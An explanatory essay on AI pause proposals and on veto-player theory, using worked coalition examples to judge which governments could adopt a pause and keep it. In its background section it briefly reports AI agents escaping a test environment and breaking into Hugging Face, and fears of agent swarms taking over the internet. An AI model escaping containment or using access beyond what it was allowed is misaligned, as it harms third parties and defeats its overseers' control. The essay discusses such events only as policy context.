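# Veto Players and the AI Pause: Which States Could Adopt One and Keep It

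## What an AI pause would ask of a government

An AI pause is a binding halt or cap on developing AI systems above some level of capability or computing power, for a fixed or indefinite period. Nearly all proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Most AI research would continue, and chatbots already on the market would remain available.

That definition requires a pause to be binding. A company that promises to slow down can drop the promise when a competitor pulls ahead. Only a government, or several governments together, can turn the promise into an obligation. So whether a pause is possible depends partly on who has to agree before a restriction takes effect, and on what happens to it once the people who adopted it leave office.

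### From the 2023 letter to the calls of 2026

The idea reached a wide public in March 2023. In an open letter, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, asked AI companies to stop training models larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for six months. If the companies did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium, which would suspend the training by law or order. In its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), FLI said it did not want to ban all AI research or withdraw products already on sale. It cited a precedent in biology, where scientists halted experiments with recombinant DNA and settled on safety rules at the Asilomar conference of 1975. It also conceded that the safeguards it hoped for would take longer than six months to build.

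No leading company stopped, and even the people most worried about AI were not especially fond of the request. *Pause For Thought*, the blog Astral Codex Ten's account of a debate on pausing later that year, reports that the organisers could not find any participant willing to defend a plain six-month halt. Most people expected the companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, so the halt would leave everyone roughly where they had started.

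FLI's next large campaign dropped the fixed period. On 22 October 2025, as Bloomberg reported in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), scientists and public figures called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which FLI defines as AI able to outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the two conditions for lifting it: most scientists would have to agree that developers can build such a system safely and keep it under control, and the public would have to be firmly in favour. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, said it was not a moratorium in the usual sense but a demand for adequate safety measures. The difference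 is slight for a government, because either way developers would have to stop until someone decided that the conditions had been met. FLI did not specify who would decide.

In 2026, calls to slow or pause AI development began to come from inside the industry. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. That summer, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. Senator Sanders argued in *Pause AI Development NOW* (2026) that the incident was reason enough to stop at once. Nine days after his post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which asked the whole industry to slow down. Sam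 Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed within a day, AFP reported in *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*, published by Gulf News.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. He argues that an extra year or two would be useful now. He adds that "pacing" does not mean halting training, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a real stop infeasible and undesirable.

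Heads of government have been vaguer. On 21 September 2026, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) that AI must stay under human control. The next day, according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), the UN Secretary-General asked for "responsible pacing", and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. None of these statements is binding on AI developers.

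### Four measures that share a name

People use "pause" to mean at least four measures, and a government that adopts one may not restrict the activities covered by the other three.

The most literal measure is a cap on training, the stage at which a model acquires its abilities. The size of a training run is measured by the total number of arithmetic operations the computers perform, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects superintelligence to be lethal. It would prohibit any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a trillion trillion operations, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Developers have already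 exceeded that limit; the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations to train. Existing models would stay in use under the draft.

But a cap on computing power becomes less effective over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same number of operations. A model trained at the permitted limit in a few years could be much stronger than one trained there today. Scher and colleagues therefore also propose banning research into better training methods, which is a much more intrusive thing to ask of a state than counting chips.

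Under a limit on release or access, a developer may train whatever it likes but may not offer the result to some or all customers. The United States came close to this in June 2026, when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, the international relations researcher Muhammad Amir notes that the company could comply only by switching the models off for everyone. An order like that stops use of the models, but it can stop development only indirectly, by cutting the revenue that pays for the next model, and it need not restrict what a company does internally with an unreleased model.

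A government could also limit the building of data centres, the warehouses of chips on which companies train models and run them for customers. A construction freeze would slow both development and use, with an effect that grows over years, but it would stop neither because existing data centres would keep working. It would also partly address a standard objection to a training cap, which *Pause For Thought* calls "compute overhang": if chips keep improving and accumulating while training stands still, capability could jump suddenly when the pause ends instead of rising in small steps. With fewer new data centres, fewer chips would accumulate, though chips could improve just as fast.

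The newest proposal is a ban on AI that automates AI research. The worry is recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of models does more of the work of building the next and progress outruns human understanding of it. Amodei reports that this has begun across the industry and has driven a sharp acceleration since the summer of 2026. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's president, wants every country to halt it by law, and *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) calls for immediate limits on companies' use of it. A ban would stop the fastest route to stronger models while leaving human researchers free to continue, and customers would notice nothing at first.

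It is hard to say where such a ban would begin. Amodei observes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models already write most of the code at major AI companies, so a ban on all AI assistance would forbid much of their ordinary work. He proposes a waiting period instead. According to Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. If Congress enacted that, the law would impose a short pause on one activity with every new model. Enforcement would need people inside the company, since the activity is not visible from outside. Amodei proposes a team of independent evaluators with the same access as employees.

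Of the four, the training cap and the research ban are AI pauses in the strict sense. The other two matter because some governments may have the power to impose only those.

### Where the developers are

A state can only halt development within its reach, and frontier development happens in very few countries. As of December 2026, the strongest models on the market come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are some months behind. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries paused, the next contender would take perhaps a couple of years.

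AI investment is also concentrated in the United States and China. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, says the two countries together outspend the rest of the world. It puts private AI investment in the United States at $110 billion and projects Chinese AI investment of $98 billion in 2025. The figures are not directly comparable, because the American one counts only private money.

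The European Union has Mistral, in Paris, which builds general-purpose models but does not lead the field. Germany has no company at the frontier. (Google's DeepMind is based in London, outside the EU, and has an American parent.) A training cap would therefore cost Germany almost nothing and stop almost nobody there, while an American cap would interrupt work at some of the most valuable companies in the world. The EU is a large market that foreign developers want to sell into, so its strongest instrument is the limit on release, which stops use. European governments' willingness to adopt and keep a restriction is still evidence of how their institutions behave, but an easy German pause would not show that an American one would be easy too.

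### Adopting, keeping and reversing

Three tests apply to any state that considers one of these measures.

The first is speed, meaning the time from a serious proposal to a restriction in force. Amodei thinks political institutions are slow, and in September 2026 he feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents like the one in the Hugging Face incident could take over the entire internet. If he is roughly right, a statute that takes two years to negotiate would come too late, though two years would be soon enough if the danger is a decade further off.

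The second test is how long a government would have to maintain the pause, and the proposals differ widely on this. Six months, as in the 2023 letter, fits within a single government's term. Amodei's year or two probably does as well. Scher and colleagues propose a halt that could last decades. A twenty-year pause would have to survive five American presidential terms, and each new president would be free to campaign against it. The superintelligence statement has no end date.

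The third test is how easily a state can reverse the restriction, though it is not obvious whether reversal should be easy or hard.

Anyone who wants a pause will see easy reversal as a defect. Companies that expect the pause to collapse will keep their chips and staff ready and wait. Foreign governments will hesitate to match a restraint that the next election could remove. Amir argues that the United States and China would each have to give up an advantage today without being able to confirm that the other had done the same. A pause that is hard to undo goes some way towards a credible commitment, a promise others can rely on because breaking it would be difficult or damaging, but it does not solve the problem of secret cheating.

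But a pause can also be a mistake, or turn into one. *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel answered Sanders by asking what the pause would be for and arguing that it could make an AI takeover more likely. Even people who disagree with Patel could want a way to end the pause in case Patel is right. Some versions of the pause also depend on ending on time. *Pause For Thought* describes a "surgical" pause, in which the leading country stops just before AI becomes dangerous and spends its lead on safety research. If the lead is two years, the pause should last slightly less than two years. A state that could not lift the restriction on time would let a less careful rival take the lead, which the plan was meant to prevent.

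Experience suggests that restrictions can be harder to lift than their sponsors expect. In the 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett listed supposedly temporary moratoria that became permanent, including the ban on above-ground nuclear tests and various bans on genetic engineering. Few people regret the end of atmospheric testing, so a lasting ban is not always a bad outcome. Nora Belrose, also in that debate, predicted that the decision to lift an AI pause would become a culture-war issue with little connection to the state of safety research. This seems the more serious warning. The institutions that decide whether to end a pause cannot easily tell a well-founded correction from a surrender to lobbying, and a rule that makes it easier to correct a mistake will usually also make it easier to give in to lobbyists.

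All three tests depend largely on how many people or bodies can block a change in policy. Political scientists call these veto players. Examples include a president who can refuse to sign a law, a second chamber that must pass it, and a small party whose departure would bring down a coalition. Frontier development is broadly legal at present, so veto players who dislike a pause protect the developers. Once a pause is in force, veto players can protect it, because lifting it also needs their consent. A country with many veto players who want different things will tend to be slow to adopt a restriction and slow to drop it, while a country with only one can do both quickly. Emergencies loosen these constraints somewhat. Wilkinson and colleagues expect an AI crisis to "compress decision timelines" and "weaken vetoes", which would help a government impose a pause in a hurry and might help a later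 one lift it.

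## How veto players hold a policy in place

The idea that a free government needs people who can block decisions is much older than political science. Montesquieu wanted each chamber of a legislature to be able to reject the other's decisions, and James Madison defended the American separation of powers on similar grounds. The political scientist George Tsebelis made the idea precise enough to compare any two governments.

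Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, compared governments by how easily they could change a policy. In his model, this depends on how many actors have to agree (the veto players), how far apart their positions are, and how united each of them is internally. Earlier scholars had mostly compared presidential governments with parliamentary ones, one chamber with two, and two parties with many. Tsebelis's model groups the United States with Italy because both have several veto players, even though they have almost no institutions in common. Britain normally has one veto player. Tsebelis (2002) extended the model to book length in *Veto Players*.

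Tsebelis calls veto players institutional if a constitution creates them and partisan if they arise from party politics. The theory assumes that anyone who holds a veto will use it against policies that harm her interests, which Ganghof (2003) considers plausible even without evidence. It is harder to work out what happens when several veto players have to agree.

### A scale from no limits to a full halt

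Every possible policy on AI development can be placed on a line from 0 to 10, where 0 means no legal limits, 10 means a ban on all frontier development, and the numbers in between mean increasingly strict caps. Each veto player has an ideal point, the policy it likes best, and judges every other policy only by its distance from that point. A party with an ideal point of 5 likes 4 and 6 equally, and prefers either to 3 or 8.

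A veto player compares a proposal with the status quo rather than with her ideal point. The status quo is whatever the law provides if nothing passes, which is usually the policy in force. Miller (2017) sets out the simplest form of this comparison in *Executive Veto Power and Constitutional Design*. Every status quo *s* has a mirror image, 2*a* − *s*, which is the policy equally far from the player's ideal point *a* on the other side. The player prefers every policy between the two to the status quo.

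In an imaginary country, three parties govern together, and any of them can bring the government down. The Growth party's ideal point is 3, the Centre party's is 5 and the Caution party's is 8. The country has no limits on AI, so *s* = 0. The Growth party will accept any cap up to 6, because 6 and 0 are both three steps from its ideal point. (This assumes that a party says yes when it is indifferent, as the Growth party is at 6.) The Centre party will accept any cap up to 10. The Caution party's upper bound would be 16, which is off the scale, so it will also accept any cap.

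All three parties therefore find any policy between 0 and 6 at least as good as the status quo. Tsebelis calls this set the winset and uses its size to measure how easily a policy can change. He reasons that a large winset contains more proposals that could win, so one of them is more likely to satisfy outside conditions such as a budget. He adds that a small winset allows only small changes, which the parties may not bother to make if bargaining takes a lot of effort.

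The Growth party alone sets the limit of 6, because it is the most reluctant. The limit would still be 6 if the Caution party moved from 8 to 10, or if five more parties at 7 joined the coalition.

Now suppose that the parties pass a cap at 6. It becomes the new status quo, and each party compares further proposals with it.

| Party | Ideal point | Would accept in place of 0 | Would accept in place of 6 |
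|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 3 | 0 to 6 | 0 to 6 |
| Centre | 5 | 0 to 10 | 4 to 6 |
| Caution | 8 | 0 to 10 | 6 to 10 |
| All three | | 0 to 6 | only 6 itself |

The law cannot change because the Caution party vetoes anything looser and the other two veto anything stricter. Such a policy is in the core, which *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity* (Tsebelis, 2025) defines as the set of points with an empty winset. When policy lies on a single scale and every party must agree to a change, the core runs from the lowest ideal point to the highest, here from 3 to 8. Outside the core, all the parties want to move policy in the same direction. A cap at 2, for example, would be too loose for all three, and they could agree to tighten it to anything up to 4.

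The whole one-dimensional model fits into three lines. Let *L* be the lowest ideal point among the veto players and *H* the highest.

- If the status quo is below *L*, the players can move it up, as far as 2*L* − *s*.
- If it is above *H*, they can move it down, as far as 2*H* − *s*.
- If it lies between *L* and *H*, they cannot move it at all.

### Number, distance and cohesion

Tsebelis proves that an additional veto player never enlarges the winset. If four players all accept a proposal, any three of them also accept it, so adding the fourth can only shrink the winset or leave it unchanged.

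If the Centre party, for example, left the coalition, the other two could pass exactly the same policies as before, whatever the status quo. The Centre party stands between the Growth and Caution parties, so it gains from any change that benefits them both. Tsebelis says that they absorb it. In 1995 he applied this absorption rule to institutions with the same political make-up, so that two chambers with identical membership count as one. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, extended the rule to any number of policy dimensions. A player's veto makes no difference if her ideal point lies inside the area that the other players' ideal points enclose. If all the others prefer a proposal to the status quo, their ideal points lie on the proposal's side of a line halfway between the two. Her ideal point must then lie on that side as well, so she also prefers the proposal.

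Tsebelis illustrates the rule with the French president, whose signature the government needs for an ordinance but not for an ordinary law. When the president and the parliamentary majority come from the same camp, the president can still refuse to sign but has no reason to. When President Mitterrand, a Socialist, faced a right-wing majority, he refused to sign the government's ordinances, so the government had to submit the same measures to parliament as bills.

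The distance between veto players often matters more than their number. If the Growth party's ideal point were 1 instead of 3, the coalition could agree on nothing stricter than 2, and its core would stretch from 1 to 8. Two parties at 1 and 9 hold a policy in place more firmly than six parties between 4 and 6. In France, the Socialists and Communists governed together from 1981 to 1984, but they were so far apart on economic policy that the Socialists had to end the coalition before they could enact an austerity programme.

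The model has so far treated each party as one person, but real parties and chambers contain many people who decide by vote. This makes little difference when policies vary along a single scale, because a majority vote then follows the preference of the member in the middle. With two or more issues, there is usually no such member. Different majorities can form around different packages, so a chamber may accept a wider range of policies than a single person at its centre would.

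Tsebelis measures the extra range with a circle called the yolk. Draw every line that splits the members so that neither side alone has a majority. The yolk is the smallest circle that touches all those lines. If its centre is a distance *d* from the status quo and its radius is *r*, every policy that a majority would accept lies within *d* + 2*r* of the centre. A united party has a small yolk and accepts little more than one person in its place would. A divided party has a larger yolk and can form majorities for more policies, which makes policy somewhat easier to change. Tsebelis thinks this helps to explain why smaller reforms could pass after President Clinton's ambitious health plan failed in Congress. In his account, single individuals in the positions of the House, the Senate and the President would have blocked even the smaller reforms.

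The effect of cohesion reverses when a body needs more than a simple majority. Tsebelis imagines seven legislators, spaced evenly from 1 to 7, who want to amend a constitution. If five must agree, they cannot change a provision between 3 and 5. If six must agree, that range grows to 2 through 6. The range would shrink if their positions were closer together, so division makes change harder here, as it does among separate veto players. One chamber with a supermajority rule can therefore hold a policy in place almost as well as several chambers.

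### Who writes the proposal

In the example, the three parties could pass any cap up to 6. The choice within that range depends on the agenda setter, the player who makes a proposal the others must accept or reject. If the Growth party drafts the bill, it proposes 3, its ideal point, and the others accept because they prefer 3 to no cap. The Centre party would propose 5. The Caution party would like 8 but cannot get it, so it would propose 6, the strictest cap the Growth party will accept.

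Gehlbach's textbook chapter *Veto Players* (2013) distinguishes predicting how stable a policy is from predicting what will replace it. The number and preferences of the veto players are enough for the first, but the second also requires knowing who proposes and who responds. According to Tsebelis, the names of political systems are misleading about who proposes, the role he calls agenda setter. In a presidential system the legislature usually sets the agenda, because it sends the president a finished bill. In a parliamentary system the government does, because ministers draft most laws and have many ways to steer them through parliament.

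The power to draft matters less when veto players disagree more. With the Growth party at 3, the outcome can fall anywhere from 3 to 6, depending on who drafts. With the Growth party at 1, it can fall only between 1 and 2. If the Growth party wants no limits at all, no cap can pass, whoever drafts it.

An agenda setter can also ask for too much. Suppose the Caution party insists on a cap at 8. The Growth party considers that five steps too strict and the present law only three steps too loose, so it vetoes the cap. The country is left with no limits, though all three parties would have preferred a cap at 5. Miller finds that the same thing can happen when a legislature passes its favourite bill without anticipating the president's veto, which can leave both with a status quo they wanted to change. Advocates of a full halt would face this problem at the final vote, whether or not it helps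 to ask for one earlier.

The reluctant Growth party can announce in advance that it will veto anything above 3. If the others believed this threat, the Caution party would have to propose 3. But they have some reason to doubt it, because the Growth party would rather have a cap at 5 than none, so vetoing such a bill would go against its own interest.

### After an election

Suppose the Caution party drafted the bill and the cap passed at 6. Some years later, the public has lost interest in AI risk, and an election returns the same three parties with new positions: Growth at 1, Centre at 2 and Caution at 5. All three now think the cap is too strict, and Growth and Centre would be willing to repeal it.

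The Caution party's ideal point is 5, so it will accept a move from 6 to 4 but nothing looser. If the Growth party controls the agenda, it proposes 4, and that becomes the law. The new core runs from 1 to 5, so the weakened cap stays in place until someone's position changes again.

If these same three parties had inherited no cap, they would have started from 0, and the Growth party, at 1, would have accepted nothing stricter than 2. The same parties with the same opinions therefore end up with a cap of at least 4 with the inherited cap and at most 2 without it, and the difference is due only to an earlier government's decision.

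Tsebelis's general rule is that an election makes a policy open to change only if it was in the old core and is outside the new one. Here the old core ran from 3 to 8 and the new one runs from 1 to 5, so a cap above 5 became open to cuts, while a cap between 3 and 5 would have survived the election unchanged. In his own example, a seven-member legislature shifts sharply to the right, with three members taking positions that nobody held before and two not moving. Only a small part of the constitution becomes open to change if amending it takes five votes, and none of it does if amending takes six, because at least one of the two who did not move must then consent.

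In a country where one party governs alone, by contrast, a government with an ideal point of 5 passes a cap at 5 without bargaining. The next government, also a single party, has an ideal point of 0 and repeals the cap. The status quo changes with the government, and a third government could restore the cap just as quickly. Tsebelis connects this to the common complaint in Britain about frequent policy reversals, whereas Americans complain about gridlock.

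With several veto players, replacing one has less effect, but the effect depends greatly on which one is replaced. In the original coalition, with the cap at 6, replacing the Growth party with a party at 0 would leave the law where it was, because the Caution party would still defend it. If a party at 1 replaced the Caution party instead, the remaining defender would be the Centre party at 5, and the law could fall to 4.

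### Trading safety against national advantage

Governments judge AI policy on safety and on whether it helps put their country ahead of its rivals. This second concern can produce agreements that would look impossible if safety were the only concern.

National advantage can have its own scale, from 0 for no special measures to 10 for everything a state might do to stay ahead, such as controls on chip exports or large military AI programmes. Two parties have to agree. The Caution party wants 8 on safety and 0 on advantage, because it thinks advantage measures speed up a race. A Security party wants 0 on safety and 8 on advantage. The country currently has neither kind of policy.

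The Security party already has the safety policy it wants, so it will block a cap on its own. The Caution party will likewise block any measure that serves only national advantage, because it already has the policy it wants on that scale. But the two can agree on a package that sets both scales at 4. The package cuts each party's straight-line distance from its ideal point from 8 steps under the status quo to about 5.7 (the square root of 4² + 4²), so both are better off. On a graph, each party accepts every point inside a circle centred on its ideal point and passing through the status quo. The winset is the area where the circles overlap.

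The package is stable once it has passed. The Security party would like to drop the cap and keep the export controls, but the Caution party would veto that, because it accepted the controls in exchange for the cap. This protection lasts only while neither party can undo half of the deal alone. If a minister from the Security party could lift the cap by order, the Caution party would have agreed to the export controls and received very little in return.

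A second policy dimension can also create obstacles. The Centre party in the earlier coalition had no influence because it stood between the other two on safety. If it cared more about national advantage than either of them, it would no longer stand between them, so they could no longer absorb it. A player who looks redundant on AI safety may therefore hold a real veto when the debate turns to China.

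This trade exchanges one policy for another. Tsebelis leaves out deals in which a player consents in return for a separate reward, such as money for a legislator's district, and those deals could make still more agreements possible.

### Why a hard pause to pass is a hard pause to repeal

The examples lead to the model's central result for an AI pause. Suppose a country has no limits and considers a cap at 6. A player prefers the cap if her ideal point is above 3, halfway between the two policies, and prefers no limits if it is below 3. The country can therefore adopt the cap only if every veto player is at 3 or above, and can repeal it completely only if every veto player is at 3 or below. If there are veto players on both sides of 3, the country can do neither and keeps whichever policy it already has.

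Tsebelis concludes that institutions that protect good policies also protect bad ones. He takes no side on whether stability is desirable, because that depends on whether someone likes the status quo. Supporters of an AI pause are in an awkward position because they want policy to be easy to change until a pause is adopted and hard to change afterwards.

The most reluctant veto player decides how strict a pause can be when it is adopted, and the most committed one decides how far it can be weakened later. In the original coalition, the Caution party did not make a stricter cap possible, but without it the other two parties could have cut the cap from 6 to 4 as soon as they wanted to. To pass a pause, campaigners would therefore need to persuade every opponent with a veto, but to defend it they would need to keep only one strong supporter with a veto.

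Veto players can keep a law in place after the alarm that produced it has faded. Suppose that the Growth party normally wants no limits, so no cap can pass. An AI accident moves it to 3 for a few months, and in that time the coalition adopts a cap at 6. The fear then fades and the Growth party returns to 0, but the Caution party is still at 8 and vetoes every cut. Under a single ruler with the same change of mind, the cap would disappear along with the fear. Likewise, if every party briefly stops worrying about AI and they repeal the cap, one party that stays at 0 can prevent its return.

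A moderate pause is harder to repeal completely than a strict one. A full halt at 10 can pass only if every veto player is at 5 or above, and it can be completely repealed once all of them are at 5 or below. Complete repeal of a cap at 4 requires all of them to be at 2 or below, so a government that accepts a partial cut may save what remains. The calculation assumes that people dislike a law that is too strict exactly as much as one that is too loose by the same amount. This simplifies the algebra but is probably false for many politicians.

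Veto players also protect the text of a law better than its effect. They can prevent the repeal of a pause, but they can also block the updates that would keep it from weakening. A cap on computing power loosens as training methods improve, even if nobody amends it. In the original coalition, a cap that slides from 6 to 4 is still inside the core, and the Growth party will veto any attempt to restore it because the slide brings policy closer to what the party wants. All three parties would agree to tighten the cap only if it slid below 3, and even then they would not return it to 6.

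Veto players slow a policy change only when they disagree about it, so no number of them can protect a pause that they all want to end. If new evidence or a new rival abroad convinced every one of them that the cap was a mistake, they could repeal it together. This is some comfort for people who worry about being stuck with a bad pause, although a single stubborn player can block the repeal.

### Why a single ruler may still keep a policy

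The model shows which changes are possible, but not whether any of them will happen. Tsebelis writes that countries with many distant veto players will have stable policies, while countries with one veto player *may* have unstable ones. If the only player's ideal point is 6 and doesn't change for thirty years, the cap stays at 6 throughout.

A government that is the only veto player can change policy but may choose not to. Socialist parties governed Sweden and Norway alone for long periods, and Tsebelis argues that they could have reversed their earlier policies at any time but may not have wanted to. In Britain in the 1950s and 1960s, the Conservative and Labour parties agreed on so much that commentators merged the names of two of their leading politicians into "Butskellism", and a change of government replaced the only veto player without changing policy much. In Japan, the Liberal Democrats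 stayed in power for decades, so when policy changed, it was because the party had changed its mind.

The model predicts that large policy changes should be rare in all countries with many veto players. Countries with few should differ widely, since some of their governments will use their freedom to change policy and others will not. Tsebelis expects the same pattern in constitutional amendments, with few amendments in any country where amending is difficult and widely varying numbers where it is easy. One example of a single party that kept a policy for decades therefore does not refute the theory. Repeated large reversals in a country with several distant veto players would be a much more serious problem, provided that researchers had identified the players and their positions correctly.

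The model also leaves out how long agreement takes. A coalition whose winset runs from 0 to 6 might agree on a cap in a week or argue about it for two years, and Tsebelis's diagrams would look the same either way. Bargaining among several parties usually takes longer than one leader's decision, but that is a separate assumption, which matters to people who think only a few months remain.

When a foreign government decides whether to match another country's pause, it matters whether that pause could be reversed at any moment, even if it ends up lasting as long as one that could not. If the other country has several veto players, the foreign government needs to find one who firmly supports the pause and is likely to keep her veto. If the country has a single ruler, the foreign government has to predict what that ruler, and eventually a successor, will want. The ruler may be sincere and the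 pause may last for decades, but other countries would learn that only over time.

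## Counting veto players, and how well the theory predicts

We assumed that three parties held vetoes in the last section's imaginary country, but in a real country researchers have to work out who holds one, and a mistake can reverse the prediction. If they overlook a veto player who wants no limits on AI, they will predict a pause that cannot pass.

### Who counts

Tsebelis counts veto players in three steps. First, he lists every person or body whose consent the constitution requires for a new law. Second, if a stable majority of parties controls one of those bodies, he replaces that body with the parties in the majority. Finally, he removes any player the others absorb, meaning one whose position lies among theirs. A country with a veto-holding president and a three-party coalition in parliament has four veto players before the last step, and three after it if the president shares one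 party's views.

Tsebelis gives every governing party a veto and no opposition party one, whatever the type of coalition. Few people object to this for a minimal winning coalition, which loses its majority if any member leaves. But an oversized coalition can win a vote even when one of its members opposes it, and a minority government needs votes from opposition parties. As Angelova, Bäck and colleagues (2017) explain in *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe*, Tsebelis thinks that outvoting a partner puts the coalition at risk, and that a minority government usually stands in the political centre, where it can find an ally on either side. The political scientist Kaare Strøm doubts that a small party the coalition doesn't need for its majority would carry out a threat to resign, since it would lose its ministries and the government would survive.

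Some votes also can't be won. If one of six equal parties votes against everything, a bill that needs four of the six must win over four of the other five. Absences have the same effect where the rules require a majority of all members. If a third of them are away, three quarters of those present must agree.

A second chamber counts as a veto player if it can block a law and is controlled by different parties from the first chamber. The British House of Lords can only delay most bills, so Tsebelis leaves it out, although he and Jeannette Money found cases in which delaying a bill until the next election killed it. Ganghof and Eppner (2016) point out that some democracies, including Denmark, have abolished second-chamber vetoes, and that this is more likely where the two chambers have often had different majorities.

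A court that can strike down laws under the constitution is a veto player too, but Tsebelis usually drops it from the count at the last step, because politicians choose judges whose views fall within the range of their own. Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, offers a counterexample from German taxation. The parties and the Constitutional Court agreed that the state should tax different kinds of income equally. But the parties also had budgets to balance and elections to win, so they preferred unequal taxes, and the court became a serious obstacle. Judges who share a government's fear of AI could likewise reject the specific pause that government wrote.

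A court that only interprets ordinary laws has no veto, because parliament can overrule it by amending the law. But the court gains power when the veto players disagree, because they cannot agree on an amendment to overrule it. If a divided legislature did pass a pause, judges would have considerable freedom to decide which training runs it covered.

The count can differ between policies in the same country. An American law needs the House, the Senate and the President, but Congress has given control of monetary policy to an independent central bank, so for interest rates Tsebelis would count the bank alone. An agency with the power to license training runs would likewise be the only veto player on licensing, as long as the legislature left it that power.

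Referendums can remove veto players. A president who can put a question directly to the voters can bypass a hostile chamber, and needs only a proposal that most voters prefer to the status quo. She may misjudge the voters, as Charles de Gaulle did in 1969. Where citizens can force a vote by collecting signatures, whichever group collects enough of them sets the agenda, and Tsebelis expects rich groups with extreme aims to do well if they can pay people to collect signatures.

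Companies and armies hold no formal veto. Tsebelis concedes that army officers may have a real one in some countries, but he leaves them out of the general theory. He treats companies as influences on the players who have vetoes. If the Growth party opposes a cap because an AI developer pays for its campaigns, the number of veto players stays the same and only the party's ideal point moves. This keeps the count simple but leaves much of the politics of an AI pause out of the model.

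### Veto points, and a score for every country

Interest groups play a much larger role in Ellen Immergut's account. In 1992 she compared health policy in Sweden, France and Switzerland by looking for veto points, the stages at which opponents can stop a bill. In her view, each extra stage gives doctors, insurers or other threatened groups another chance to demand concessions. Applying this to a pause would mean finding and counting the stages at which AI developers and chip makers could get a hearing.

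Jochem (2003) compared the two approaches as explanations of European welfare reforms and argues that they are distinct. Immergut herself later became less confident in veto points. Ganghof and Schulze (2015), in *Vetospieler und Institutionen*, report that she and Karen Anderson compared pension reforms across Western Europe and found that neither approach could explain the differences without adding electoral competition.

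Witold Henisz, a management scholar, wanted a number that investors could use to compare countries. *POLCON_2005 Codebook* (Henisz 2015) explains how he calculates it. The main version includes up to three players: the executive, the lower chamber and the upper chamber. The score runs from 0, where the executive can do as it likes, towards 1, where nobody can change anything.

Henisz assumes no knowledge of what the players want, so with one chamber he treats the executive's ideal point, the chamber's ideal point and the status quo as random points on a line from 0 to 1. On average the three points fall at 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and all six orders are equally likely. In two of the orders the status quo is in the middle, so the executive and the chamber want to move in opposite directions and the constraint is 1. In the other four they want to move the same way and can agree on a range covering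 half the line, so the constraint is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. The average constraint is (1 + 1 + 4 × 1/2) / 6 = 2/3. A second independent chamber raises the average to 4/5.

He then adjusts the score for parties, using *F*, the probability that two legislators picked at random belong to different parties. If the executive's party controls the single chamber, the score is *F* × 2/3, because a fragmented majority is harder to manage. If the opposition controls it, the score is (1 − *F*) × 2/3, because a fragmented opposition is easier to get around.

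| Who controls the single chamber | *F* | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No effective legislature | – | 0 |
| Executive's party | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Executive's party | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Opposition | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Opposition | 3/4 | 1/6 |

In a country with two chambers and two parties of nearly equal size, *F* and 1 − *F* are both about 1/2, so the formula gives a score of about 0.4 whether the president's party controls both chambers, one or neither. Yet that control would affect how easily the president could pass an AI law. The score is 0 for any state without an effective legislature, however divided its ruling party is. Henisz acknowledges that he leaves out agenda setting, the military and informal institutions.

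QoG's *Political Constraints Index V* describes another version of the index, which adds courts and regional governments. According to *Measures of Political Risk* (2016), the World Bank's own measure counts veto players and uses the competitiveness of elections to judge whether they are independent of one another. Such scores are useful for comparing a hundred countries at once, but much less useful for a single proposal, since none of them includes what the players think of AI.

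Henisz's investors worry that a government will change the rules after they have built something, and a foreign government deciding whether to match a pause has the same worry. *The Institutional Environment for Economic Growth* (Henisz, 2000) found that countries' constraint scores had a significant effect on their growth. Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins call a state *decisive* if it can change its policy and *resolute* if it can stick to it. They argue that a state with more effective vetoes is more resolute and less decisive.

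Mariano Tommasi and his co-authors doubt that states must trade the ability to keep promises for the ability to adapt. As Ganghof and Schulze summarise the argument, politicians who expect to take part in future decisions have less reason to lock in today's policy, because they can defend their interests when it changes. Politicians who expect to lose power will try to bind their successors, for example with a treaty, a constitutional clause or an independent agency. A country with many veto players who all expect to keep taking part in decisions could therefore keep its promises and still adapt.

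### What the tests found

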